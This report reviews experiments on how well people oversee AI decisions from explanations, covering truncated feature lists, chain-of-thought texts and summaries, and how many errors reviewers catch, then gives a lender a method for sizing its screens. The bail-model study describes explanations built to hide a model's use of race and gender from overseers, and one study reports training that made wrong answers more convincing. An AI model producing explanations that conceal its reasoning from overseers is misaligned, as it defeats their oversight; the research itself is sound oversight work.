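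There were four kinds of explanation. The first was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall. The second was a coloured map of how the prediction changed as two measurements varied. The third was a *counterfactual*, a sentence describing a small change that would have altered the result. For example, a person rated high risk would have been rated low risk with a glucose reading of 150 and a BMI of 30. The fourth was the model itself, shown as an equation or a decision tree.

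For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement as true or false, but not the other. For instance, the bar chart showed how important BMI and insulin were, but not whether higher values raised or lowered the predicted risk. If a statement said that raising them would increase the risk, the correct response was "cannot infer".

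| Explanation | Correct about what it showed |
|---|---|
| Map of two measurements | 85% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

Participants did much worse on the statements that the explanations left open. Their best result was 39%, for counterfactuals, compared with the 33% expected from guessing at random among three answers. They chose "cannot infer" for an average of 1.9 of the eight questions, although it was correct for four. Random guessing would have produced it 2.7 times, so people seemed reluctant to say that an explanation didn't contain the answer.

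People understood the map and the bar chart best, and rated them easier to understand and more detailed than the other explanations. These two were also among the explanations people over-interpreted most. People often assumed that the two measurements on the map, or in the counterfactual, were the most important ones, although neither explanation included information about importance.

For the bar chart and the model itself, people who wrongly drew a conclusion were significantly more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer". People who did well on questions about what the explanations showed were no better than others at recognising what the explanations left out.

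Participants may have relied on what they already knew. Most people have heard that a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes, so someone who judged that statement true may not have misread the chart. Xuan and colleagues did ask for answers based on the explanation, but survey takers may also expect every question to have a definite answer. The statements also differed between the four explanations, so ranking the explanations is risky. Still, an overseer should avoid filling a gap with something plausible. A loan officer who knows that lenders aren't supposed to discriminate might fill the gap about postcode in the same way.

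The explanations in this experiment were all accurate, and the models were simple enough for the researchers to check, so the misunderstandings came from the readers.

### Leaving out race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested the omission that would worry most overseers. They built a model that predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The model used race and gender but ignored whether the defendant had been in jail before or had missed a court date, which most people would expect to matter.

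The participants were law students, whom Lakkaraju and Bastani call domain experts. All of them said they were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, but only 16 of the 47 recruits claimed in-depth knowledge. In the main experiment, 41 students saw either the model's actual rules or one of three simpler sets of rules that imitated it. The imitations matched the model's predictions in 97% to 99% of cases. The students then said whether they trusted the model enough to use it.

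| What students saw | Race and gender included | Jail and missed court dates included | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Imitation with all four factors | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Imitation with none of the four | No | No | 70% |
| Imitation with only the acceptable factors | No | Yes | 88% |

Almost all the students distrusted the model when the explanation mentioned race and gender, but most trusted the same model when the explanation left them out. The students' written reasons confirmed that this omission explained the difference in trust. Only about ten people saw each version, so the difference between 70% and 88% means little, but the gap between 10% and 70% is too large to put down to chance.

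The students had some reason to be careful, since the instructions warned them that the explanations showed correlations and not causes. An explanation can match a model's decisions without using the same factors. In the extreme case, two features always have the same value, the model uses the forbidden one, and the explanation names the other. The explanation would then predict every decision correctly while hiding the model's use of the forbidden feature. Postcode and race can be related closely enough for something similar to happen in lending.

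The researchers designed these explanations to mislead, so they were more than truncated. The version that 88% of students trusted left out race and also named factors the model had never used. But the students couldn't tell why race was missing, and an honest list of the top three features would also omit it if it ranked fourth.

Six other students could ask for different views of the model, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it. The group is tiny, but the result suggests that the earlier students trusted the model because of what they had been shown, not because they were indifferent to discrimination.

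### Reading the whole text and still missing how it fits together

Showing people everything doesn't guarantee they will understand how a decision came about. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with complete passages from two models' chains of thought. Their 80 participants were online workers with English as a first language and at least a bachelor's degree.

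The models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solved 15 school mathematics problems. The researchers deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the deleted one. Participants saw the reasoning up to the later sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences it depended on. As a hint, they also saw how the later sentence would have begun if the correct earlier sentence had been deleted.

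In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The earlier sentence whose removal made a difference to "Each sprint is 60 meters" was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The obvious choice was a sentence that repeats the facts of the problem, including the 60 metres.

On average, participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody got more than 48%. They spent about 52 seconds on each question, and spending longer didn't help. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right 40% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42%), so agreement between readers was weak evidence that their answer was right.

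The duplicated-evidence problem described earlier makes this result less damning. The 60-metre figure also appeared in the original question, so the model could still find it there after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeated it. A participant who chose that sentence may have correctly identified the information the model needed but failed to predict what deleting one copy would do. Many of the changes may also have affected only the order in which the model wrote things down, not its answer.

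Levy and colleagues show that people can't tell by reading a chain of thought which sentences the model's later text depends on. Someone shortening the chain by hand would naturally keep the sentences full of facts and cut the "hmm"s, and the result could read well while giving a false picture of how the model got from one step to the next.

### When people do notice

People partly account for omissions. Those who saw the shortened fault trees raised their estimates for "all other problems", but not by enough. In the student-grades experiment that Miller recounts, irrelevant facts stopped influencing people once they learned the facts had been picked at random. This suggests people can adjust if they know how somebody chose what to show them.

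The music recommender study offers more contrary evidence. Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people from the local community, none with a background in computer science, up to eight song recommendations each. After every song, a researcher asked why they thought the program had chosen it. The explanations differed in soundness and completeness:

| Soundness | Completeness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores for understanding |
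| High | Low | Some of the worst scores for understanding |
| Low | High | Second-best average understanding, but the three lowest ratings for trust |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly low scores for understanding |

At some point, every participant assumed that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. All four versions included a complete list of the information it used, but one participant asked whether it considered the lyrics after reading that list several times. These readers made the opposite mistake to the law students, because they thought there was more behind the explanation than there was.

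Participants also noticed when an explanation was too simple. Those who got the least sound version saw a single feature given as the reason for each song, and one complained that it kept going back to loudness and never used energy "or like, anything else". The recommender actually used many features. But these participants rated their explanations as incomplete as well as unsound, even though the explanations included everything else the researchers had to show. On a 21-point scale, people's ratings for accuracy and completeness differed by only 1.5 points on average. They seemed to have a general sense of whether an explanation was good, but couldn't say what was wrong with it.

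People who got the sound but incomplete version had a flawed understanding of the recommender, yet they trusted their explanations more than people who got the unsound version did, which is the more dangerous combination. Only four or five people got each version, so this pattern is worth testing but not established.

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (2019), Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert analysed responses from 286 online participants who judged whether tweets were offensive, first alone and then with a program's help. The tweets averaged about 15 words, and the program highlighted four words in each. For some participants these were the words that had most influenced the program, and for others they were random.

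Random highlights reduced trust in a program that was right 76% of the time, while genuine ones didn't. Genuine highlights also didn't lead people to trust a program that was nearly always wrong. But both kinds of highlights reduced trust in a program that was right 97% of the time. Participants' reported trust also didn't always match their behavior, so it is unclear how far these results would apply to decisions at work.

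In both studies, people reacted to something visibly odd, such as a meaningless highlight or a reason that kept recurring. It is harder to notice that a reason is missing when everything shown makes sense. For example, four well-chosen highlighted words look fine even if a fifth word that wasn't highlighted mattered just as much.

The counterfactuals in Xuan and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern. Participants were less satisfied with the level of detail in the counterfactuals than in any other explanation, but were better at recognising what the counterfactuals left out. An explanation that looks incomplete may make readers more cautious. If so, a designer who makes a three-row list look finished could make the problem worse. The later discussion of how to choose and test a display covers whether an explicit note about missing rows would help.

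### Who took part

None of these experiments tested people whose job is to check AI decisions. The car mechanics were the only professionals working in their own field, but they were judging a diagram rather than an AI system. The law students knew something about bail but had never had to decide it. The other participants were students, laboratory volunteers, members of the public or online workers.

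The evidence on whether training solves the problem is mixed. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, better-educated participants were slightly better at recognising what an explanation left out, but a background in science or technology made no significant difference. Levy and colleagues found no benefit from a technical background, a master's degree or experience with AI. The mechanics' mistakes suggest that even expertise in the subject doesn't make people think of causes they aren't shown.

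Working overseers also differ from volunteers in ways that could matter more than education. They see the same display hundreds of times, so they may learn what it tends to leave out, especially if they can open the full account. They may also face consequences for missing something, which could make them more careful. But a loan officer with sixty files to clear in a day has less time to wonder what is missing than a volunteer with one puzzling question.

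Until someone tests this on working overseers, a lender should assume that its officers will take a missing reason to be one that didn't matter. The evidence is strongest when the visible reasons are sensible and nothing on the screen suggests there are others, and a typical top-three list meets both conditions.

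## Whether people find more errors when they see more

Showing loan officers all ten rows would tell them whether postcode counted, which would help if they treat a missing reason as an unimportant one. But officers also have to notice the model's mistakes, and experiments give little reason to think that people do this better just because they see more.

Studies of this question often mix four outcomes. *Preference* is which display people like or find useful. *Trust* is how much they say they would rely on the system. *Speed* is how quickly they reach a judgment. *Errors caught* is the share of wrong answers or decisions they reject. This share means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct answers or decisions they reject.

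An overseer's main job is to catch errors, but error detection is the hardest outcome to measure because researchers need to know in advance which answers are wrong. Many studies report only the other three outcomes, and a display that improves those can make people worse at finding mistakes.

### When a model's workings distracted people

An early cautionary result comes from four online experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In these experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the model's predicted price. Some also saw how the model calculated the price, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom. The model used either two of the facts or all eight.

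People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw no workings. Their estimates would have been more accurate on average if they had followed the predictions exactly.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. People who could see the model's workings corrected the price less than people who couldn't, even though their screens showed the cause of the mistake, $1.05 million for three bathrooms.

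The result held in a second experiment with lower prices, but two changes to the procedure removed the harm. In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected the mistake as well as those who didn't. In the fourth, some people got a message in red about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the workings made essentially no difference to them, but people who got no message still did worse if they saw the workings. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers probably distracted people from the odd apartment.

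The participants were members of the public using one simple model, and the experiments measured how far they moved a price, not whether they declared it wrong. The extra material was the model's general formula. A longer list of reasons for one decision might have a different effect, so the experiments don't show that ten rows would be worse than three. But they show that having the evidence of a mistake on the screen can lead people to make less use of the rest of the case.

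### Checking answers against a source

Later experiments have tested written explanations and asked people directly whether an answer is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, ran an experiment with 162 people. An AI system had extracted facts from three news articles about conservation research, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced some answers with plausible false ones, so that on average 30% were wrong.

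One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. The last two rows of the table below are calculated from the published averages.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Usefulness rating (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
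| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Correct answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

People who saw the model's explanation missed most of the wrong answers, even though the explanation had the best scores for speed, usefulness and trust. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, so someone who read only the first four rows might choose the explanation.

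Accuracy concealed this because most of the answers were right. Out of 100 answers, the explanation group accepted 86.5 and judged 80.8 correctly. Correct answers that people accepted count towards both figures, so subtracting one from the other leaves the wrong answers they rejected minus the wrong answers they accepted:

80.8 − 86.5 = −5.7

Rejected and accepted wrong answers must add up to 30, so people rejected (30 − 5.7) / 2, or about 12, which is 40% of the wrong answers. They made up for the errors they missed by accepting nearly all the correct answers. In a lender's files, where far fewer than 30% of decisions may be wrong, missed errors would lower overall accuracy even less.

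The test was unfavorable to explanations because the researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the false ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The model sometimes objected to a false answer anyway. The 40% is therefore an example of what can happen when people mistake an argument for an independent check. A model asked to examine the answer critically might have helped them more.

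The result for the three paragraphs is more encouraging for anyone who has to shorten an account. People who saw them took over a quarter less time without a significant loss of accuracy, although they also rejected more correct answers. The full article may still be safer when an answer draws on several parts of a text. For lists and summaries, people with the article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with the paragraphs, but that difference could have been due to chance.

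*Trust Me on This* (2026), a related study of answers based on retrieved documents, found that people's trust didn't always match the quality of the answer. Showing the supporting passages raised trust more than the other explanations did, but only for factual or technical questions.

### Planted errors in six formats

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, September 2026) reports a test of how the layout of a model's reasoning affects people's ability to find a mistake in it. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats. The researchers kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six, then planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some of the solutions. Fifty participants looked for the faulty step or said there wasn't one.

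| Format | Named as favourite | Found the faulty step | False alarms | Willingness to rely on it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.04 |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.88 |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.52 |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.54 |
| The majority answer from five attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.37 |
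| A direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.32 |

The most popular format, a plan followed by the solution, was among the worst for finding errors. Plain step-by-step text was best on both measures of finding errors, and people were also most willing to rely on it. When asked which format best supported critical evaluation, participants most often chose the series of smaller questions. That format produced the most false alarms, but people also found 90.5% of the planted errors in it, so their choice was partly justified.

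Each participant checked one problem in all six formats, so the percentages for each format come from at most 50 judgments, divided between sound and faulty solutions. The false-alarm rates for plain text and for the plan match 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 26, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap in finding the faulty step, 95.5% against 57.1%, is harder to attribute to chance, but Lim and colleagues report no significance tests.

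Participants also saw six solutions to the same problem, some sound and some faulty, and could compare them, whereas real overseers usually see only one. The researchers recruited participants through announcements in classes at their university, so the results may not apply to people who review decisions for a living.

The planted errors were also unevenly distributed across formats. Every format had faulty versions for the arithmetic and logic problems, but only the smaller questions and the template had them for the factual problems, because the researchers could cleanly edit a fact in those two. Comparing those two formats with the other four is therefore risky. This imbalance doesn't explain why people did better with plain text than with the plan, since both had errors in the same kinds of problem.

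A bigger limitation for someone deciding how much to show is that the experiment varied layout much more than length. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, while a real chain of thought can run to many pages. No format resembled the summaries that AI companies show their customers. The results support using plain steps rather than elaborate structure in a short text, but they don't show whether people would find more errors in ten pages of reasoning than in a one-paragraph summary of it.

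### Raw reasoning against a summary

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, came closer to that comparison. They asked high-school graduates to judge the reasoning model DeepSeek R1's answers to science and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

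Five groups of 25 people saw the answers alongside different material. One group read the model's raw reasoning, and another read GPT-4o-mini's summary of it. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Shown with the answer | Judgments that were correct | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 60.9% | 47% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 56.2% | 64.6% | 48% |
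| Raw reasoning | 60.4% | 76.0% | 45% |
| A case for the answer | 58.3% | 75.0% | 42% |
| A case for and against it | 60.4% | 67.7% | 53% |

People who read the raw reasoning made more correct judgments than people who read the summary because they accepted more of the right answers. They also accepted more of the wrong ones, catching about 45% of them, compared with 48% for people who read the summary and 47% for people who saw no explanation.

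Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so two groups' catch rates could differ by up to about 14 points through chance alone. Even the gap between 42% and 53% is therefore uncertain. Palod and colleagues conclude that only showing people the case for and against an answer improved their ability to tell right from wrong. The idea is promising, but the figures for wrong answers are too imprecise to establish it, or to rule out a modest advantage for raw reasoning over summaries or the reverse.

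More able readers did no better with an explanation. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test in mathematics. The students correctly judged 83.6% of answers to competition-style problems when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, which is too small to show clearly that the justifications did harm.

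Programs benefited much more from seeing the justification. When Zhu and colleagues asked three small language models for an immediate verdict on the same problems, the models were right 55.0% of the time without the justification and 84.8% of the time with it. But the models did just as well without it (85.0%) when they could reason briefly before answering. The justification apparently supplied reasoning that the models could have done themselves.

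A justification may help readers only if they can use it to check the answer. Fok and Weld, cited by Zhu and colleagues, argue that explanations rarely improve joint decisions by people and AI because they seldom let people verify the answer. The results from Irons and colleagues fit this view, since a paragraph from the article is evidence about the answer, while a model's explanation is partly another claim to check.

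Training can make a model's wrong answers harder to catch. Zhu and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3.1, through its training and examined its wrong answers to school mathematics problems that the judging models had accepted before reading a justification. With the justification, the judges caught 71.7% of these errors at one stage of training, but only 60.2% after the next stage, which trained the model towards responses that people prefer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training made wrong answers sound more convincing.

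### When an error goes unnoticed

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found no sign that people who missed the flaws in an explanation at least became more cautious, which could have made a long explanation useful anyway. Each of the 800 participants read one piece of reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and in the rest the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

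| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Among people who read flawed reasoning, those who noticed the error gave the model an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed it gave 3.12, almost the same as the 3.23 from people who read sound reasoning. Noticing the error may have lowered trust, but people who already distrusted the model may also have looked harder for errors. Either way, an institution can't use its officers' confidence as evidence that they have found the mistakes.

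Missing steps were by far the hardest flaw to notice, which fits the earlier evidence that people don't allow enough for what they aren't shown. Park and colleagues accept that some readers may have thought a missing step too obvious to state, which could have lowered the detection rate. But missing steps were also the most common flaw when they used GPT-5.2 to review ordinary reasoning from six models, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the texts. So an overseer who reads every word a model wrote will often be reading an incomplete argument.

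Tone also affected how many readers reported an error, from 40.5% when the reasoning used phrases such as "without doubt" to 50.4% when it used words such as "might" and "perhaps". Their trust hardly changed. Shortening an explanation by cutting its hedges could therefore make its errors harder to find, with little effect on readers' trust.

AI models had the same weakness. Six models that could read both text and images caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the missing steps. How many missing steps a monitor found depended heavily on its instructions. It found 31% when asked a general question about errors and 79% when given a list of the possible kinds of error, and it wrongly flagged 20% of sound texts in both cases. When asked specifically about missing steps, it found 90% but also flagged half of the sound texts.

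### Overload and the displays people prefer

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who had just tried to find the errors in a sample of raw reasoning. Many described such texts as long, repetitive and badly organised. Some couldn't connect a conclusion to its premises when the model had corrected itself or changed direction. They asked for shorter versions that highlighted the main assumptions and turning points.

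Summaries feel easier to follow than full reasoning. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked separate groups of 25 people to rate either DeepSeek R1's raw reasoning or a summary of it in under 100 words. On a five-point scale, people rated their understanding of the reasoning at 4.55 with the summary and 3.46 with the raw text, and their frustration at 2.04 with the summary and 4.58 with the raw text.

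Readers also rated the summary higher for having no major gaps or missing steps (4.54, against 3.33 for the raw text), although it was a shortened version of that text. The raw reasoning may well have contained real jumps that the summary smoothed over. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on readers to judge whether an explanation is complete, because they can't see what the summariser removed. Bhambri and colleagues did not measure how many errors readers caught.

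Another approach keeps the raw text but adds a visual overview. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *RETRACE*, built two displays that divide the reasoning into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the answer. Readers first see a short summary of each phase and can click through to the original text. Eighteen people tried both displays and the plain text, with a different problem for each.

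All but one participant preferred a visual display, and participants reported a lower workload with the displays. One participant said that with the raw text "I just give up on reading it". People also described the model's strategy somewhat better with the displays, scoring a median of 1.5 out of 2 instead of 1.0, though they could draw on machine-written summaries in the displays. They were not significantly faster with the displays.

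The experiment couldn't show whether the displays helped people find wrong answers, because the problems were too easy. In every condition, 16 or 17 of the 18 participants judged the answer correctly, which left almost no room for improvement. Felder and colleagues do have good evidence about people's preferences and some about their understanding.

Chen and colleagues built a display that also marks suspected errors in red. Sixteen people rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps, but the study had no comparison group. In a separate test, the program found 80% of the errors, but fewer than a third of the sentences it marked were wrong, so someone who simply accepted the marks would be mistaken most of the time. A careful reader might still benefit from them.

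In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) gave 32 people brief or detailed accounts of the data used to train an AI system. Participants preferred the detailed accounts, even though these took more mental effort, and rated the system higher for trust and fairness after reading them. Letting people open the details gradually did not effectively reduce the effort, but it made them feel they had learned more.

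These accounts described a whole system, so they could help someone decide whether to use it but wouldn't show which of its decisions were wrong. They also gave a different kind of detail from raw reasoning. People may welcome more facts about training data but dislike reading pages of a model's false starts. If so, a general rule about how much detail people want would be of little use to a designer.

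### What remains untested

No published experiment seems to have given the same readers both raw reasoning and summaries on comparable tasks and counted the errors they caught. Palod and colleagues used different readers for each, and only half of the problems were the same for everyone. Their summaries came from GPT-4o-mini, and the summaries that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic show customers may leave out different things. Nobody appears to have run such a test with those summaries.

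Using the same readers would help because people differ widely in how suspicious they are, and a few trusting readers can shift the average of a small group. A larger test would also help. If the judgments were independent, researchers would need roughly 390 judgments of wrong answers for each display, about four times as many as Palod and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in errors caught.

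There is also little evidence on how many reasons a list should include. None of these experiments compared how many mistakes people found when shown the top three, five and ten reasons for the same decision. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied how many features the model used but showed every participant all eight facts about each apartment.

Most of the experiments also had people judge whether an answer or a line of reasoning was right, while a loan officer may need to know whether the model used something it shouldn't have. More information should help more with that question, because the postcode row contains the answer. The bail experiment supports this, since law students were far less willing to trust the model when its explanation mentioned race and gender. But those students read about a whole model. An experiment on individual decisions would need cases where the forbidden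 factor affected the decision and cases where it was present but had no effect, to see whether officers could tell them apart.

None of these studies tested working overseers over weeks or months. Practice and workload could have larger effects than the choice of display had in these experiments.

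## Choosing how much to show and checking that it is enough

A lender can set the length of its officers' screen in six steps:

1. Write down the question the officer has to answer.
2. Measure what the current screen leaves out, by comparing it with the full account and by rerunning the model with changed inputs.
3. Choose a cut-off that suits the question.
4. Mark what lies beyond the cut-off.
5. Compare the screen with the full record for a random sample of decisions.
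6. Test the screen on the officers who will use it.

### Finding the cut-off for one loan

Suppose we want to know whether the applicant's score reached the approval line of 0.65. The lender's software starts from the baseline of 0.30 and adds the contributions in order of size. The last column shows what would happen if the line were 0.70.

| Rows | Factor added | Running score | Line at 0.65 | Line at 0.70 |
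|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income | 0.60 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 2 | Repayment history | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |
| 3 | Existing debt | 0.64 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 4 | Postcode | 0.71 | Approve | Approve |
| 5 | Years in job | 0.77 | Approve | Approve |
| 6 | Recent credit enquiries | 0.72 | Approve | Approve |
| 7 | Dependants | 0.69 | Approve | Refuse |
| 8 | Savings | 0.71 | Approve | Approve |
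| 9 | Account age | 0.73 | Approve | Approve |
| 10 | Loan purpose | 0.74 | Approve | Approve |

The first two rows happen to reproduce the approval, but the third reverses it. The lender needs the *stable cut-off*, the smallest number of rows after which adding more never moves the running score across the line. With the line at 0.65, the stable cut-off is four rows.

Only someone with the whole table can find this number. An officer who sees four rows knows that each of the six hidden rows is at most 0.07, but together they could lower the score by as much as 0.42. The software should do the calculation and show the officer that no later row takes the total below the line.

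If features interact, the running score can differ from the model's output given only the top k features. The lender should then use the sufficiency test that Watson and colleagues used, filling in the other features with values from real applicants, and find the smallest k at and above which at least 95% of runs give the same decision. The same procedure works for highlighted words. It doesn't work for a chain of thought, because the sentences aren't ranked by size of contribution, so the lender has to choose which ones to show by their relevance to the question.

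### Why a fixed number of rows fails

Raising the approval line from 0.65 to 0.70 moves the stable cut-off from four rows to eight, although the applicant and her score stay the same. With the line at 0.60, one row is enough. Any fixed k will therefore give too few rows for close decisions and more than necessary for clear ones.

The share explained by a fixed k also varies. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) kept the 100 highest-ranked internal features in each layer of a language model. These accounted for 75% to 85% of the total attribution in most layers, but only about 30% in the earliest layer. Doubling the number to 200 typically added 5 to 10 percentage points.

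A fixed k may also drop a word that scored almost as high as the last one shown, or include words with low scores. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) points out both problems and recommends choosing k from the pattern of scores. In the loan table, though, gaps between scores are a poor guide to where to stop. The two widest gaps come after income and after existing debt, and a list that stopped at either point would suggest a refusal.

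*Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) describes another rule, which keeps adding features until they reach a chosen share of the total attribution. For the loan, a target of 80% gives five rows. A target of 70% gives three, and those three add up to a refusal. A share target limits how much attribution is hidden, but it doesn't ensure that the visible rows agree with the decision. The lender can calculate both the share cut-off and the stable cut-off and use whichever shows more rows, which here means five. When the stable cut-off is eight or nine, the lender should also tell the officer that the decision was finely balanced, which may be more useful than the extra rows.

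### A separate line for postcode

Postcode is on this applicant's list only because it ranks fourth. A factor that would make a decision unlawful or unfair needs its own line whatever its rank, because the cut-off is designed to reproduce the decision, not to show whether it was lawful or fair. The line should appear even when the factor's contribution is zero, so that officers never have to guess what a missing line means.

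The lender has to decide which factors get this treatment. Before building their bail model, Lakkaraju and Bastani showed 47 law students all 37 features in the data and asked which a model should use and which it should leave out. Race and gender were the features that every student chose to leave out. A lender could ask its officers and lawyers the same question, and would probably end up with a handful of lines.

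A line that reports only postcode's attribution can mislead, because other features can carry the same information. The line should therefore give the result of rerunning the model with postcode and nearest branch changed together: "Using the postcodes and branches of 20 other applicants changed the score by at most 0.07." Twenty extra runs take very little compute for a scoring model but much more for a language model that writes a page of reasoning each time, so a lender using a language model might run this check on only some of its decisions.

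### Marking what is left out

The officer also needs to know that the list is incomplete. A screen can show this with a line for all other factors, a button that opens the full account, or a warning.

The line could work like the bottom row of SHAP's waterfall chart, but with separate totals for the increases and decreases. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a line like this helps people find errors. People in the fault-tree experiments underestimated "all other problems", but they had to estimate its size themselves, whereas here the size is given. The officer still couldn't learn from a total that postcode is among the hidden factors.

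Further evidence suggests that putting extra detail behind a button may not be enough. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) studied a tutoring program that gave students hints and optional explanations of them. Of 16 students who had to open the explanation themselves, seven did so, and only three went past its first page. Among the nine who never opened it, three hadn't noticed the button and four saw no need for it. When the program displayed the first page automatically, 14 of 20 students went further. The researchers had selected students who were unlikely to seek out explanations, so loan officers might open more of them, but an officer with sixty files to clear also has reason to skip them.

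The students who saw the first page automatically also learned more. That is different from catching mistakes, which the study didn't measure.

Showing a simple version first and more on request is called *progressive disclosure*. Springer and Whittaker recommended it for explaining algorithms in *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), after testing a program that rated how positive a person's writing was. People expected a version that coloured every word by its effect on the rating to perform better than one that gave only the overall rating, but they changed their minds after using it, perhaps because the colours distracted them. Springer and Whittaker suggest starting with simplified feedback that "hides potential system errors" while people learn how the program works. That may suit someone tracking their own mood, but not an overseer, who needs to see the errors.

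Even people who explore the detail may not become more careful. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes a program that shows a language model's reasoning as a tree, which users can open and edit. Of 16 participants, seven felt more cautious about the final answer, seven felt less cautious and two felt no different.

Warnings have the weakest support. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) cautions that people may take a statement such as "this may be inaccurate or incomplete" as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. The tutoring program displayed a warning when students tried to close an explanation quickly, and seven of the ten who saw it dismissed it. Four of those seven had already spent time on an earlier explanation, so they may have had good reason to dismiss the warning. The red message about an apartment with too many bathrooms worked better, perhaps because it described a problem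 with that specific case.

On this evidence, the best choice is to keep the line for other factors always visible, with the button beside it, and to reserve warnings for specific problems. For example, the loan officer's three-row screen could add the warning "Without the other seven factors, the total would fall below the approval line." An officer can act on that warning, and it won't appear on every file.

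### Checking full records at random

A screen that works on the files its designer had in mind may fail on others. To find out how often it fails, an auditor can pick decisions at random, read the full record of each, and count the *serious omissions*, which are cases where the full record would change a careful reader's answer to the question.

If the true rate of serious omissions is p, the chance of finding none in n records is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

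p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 clean records this gives 0.99%. Medical researchers use a shortcut called the *rule of three*, which puts the bound at roughly 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review evidence on treatments, recommends it for samples of more than 30 and stresses that finding no harm doesn't prove there is none.

| Upper bound wanted | Clean records needed | If the auditor misses half of the omissions |
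|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

At five minutes a record, the 1% bound takes about 25 hours of reading and the 0.1% bound about 250. A lender should choose between them based on the error rate it will tolerate. Small audits leave wide uncertainty. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), which tested AI agents on office tasks, eight runs without damage still left an upper bound of 36.9% on the rate of damage, and sixteen left 20.6%, using a slightly stricter formula. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) calculates that if the true rate is 1%, an audit of 96 cases will find nothing 38% of the time.

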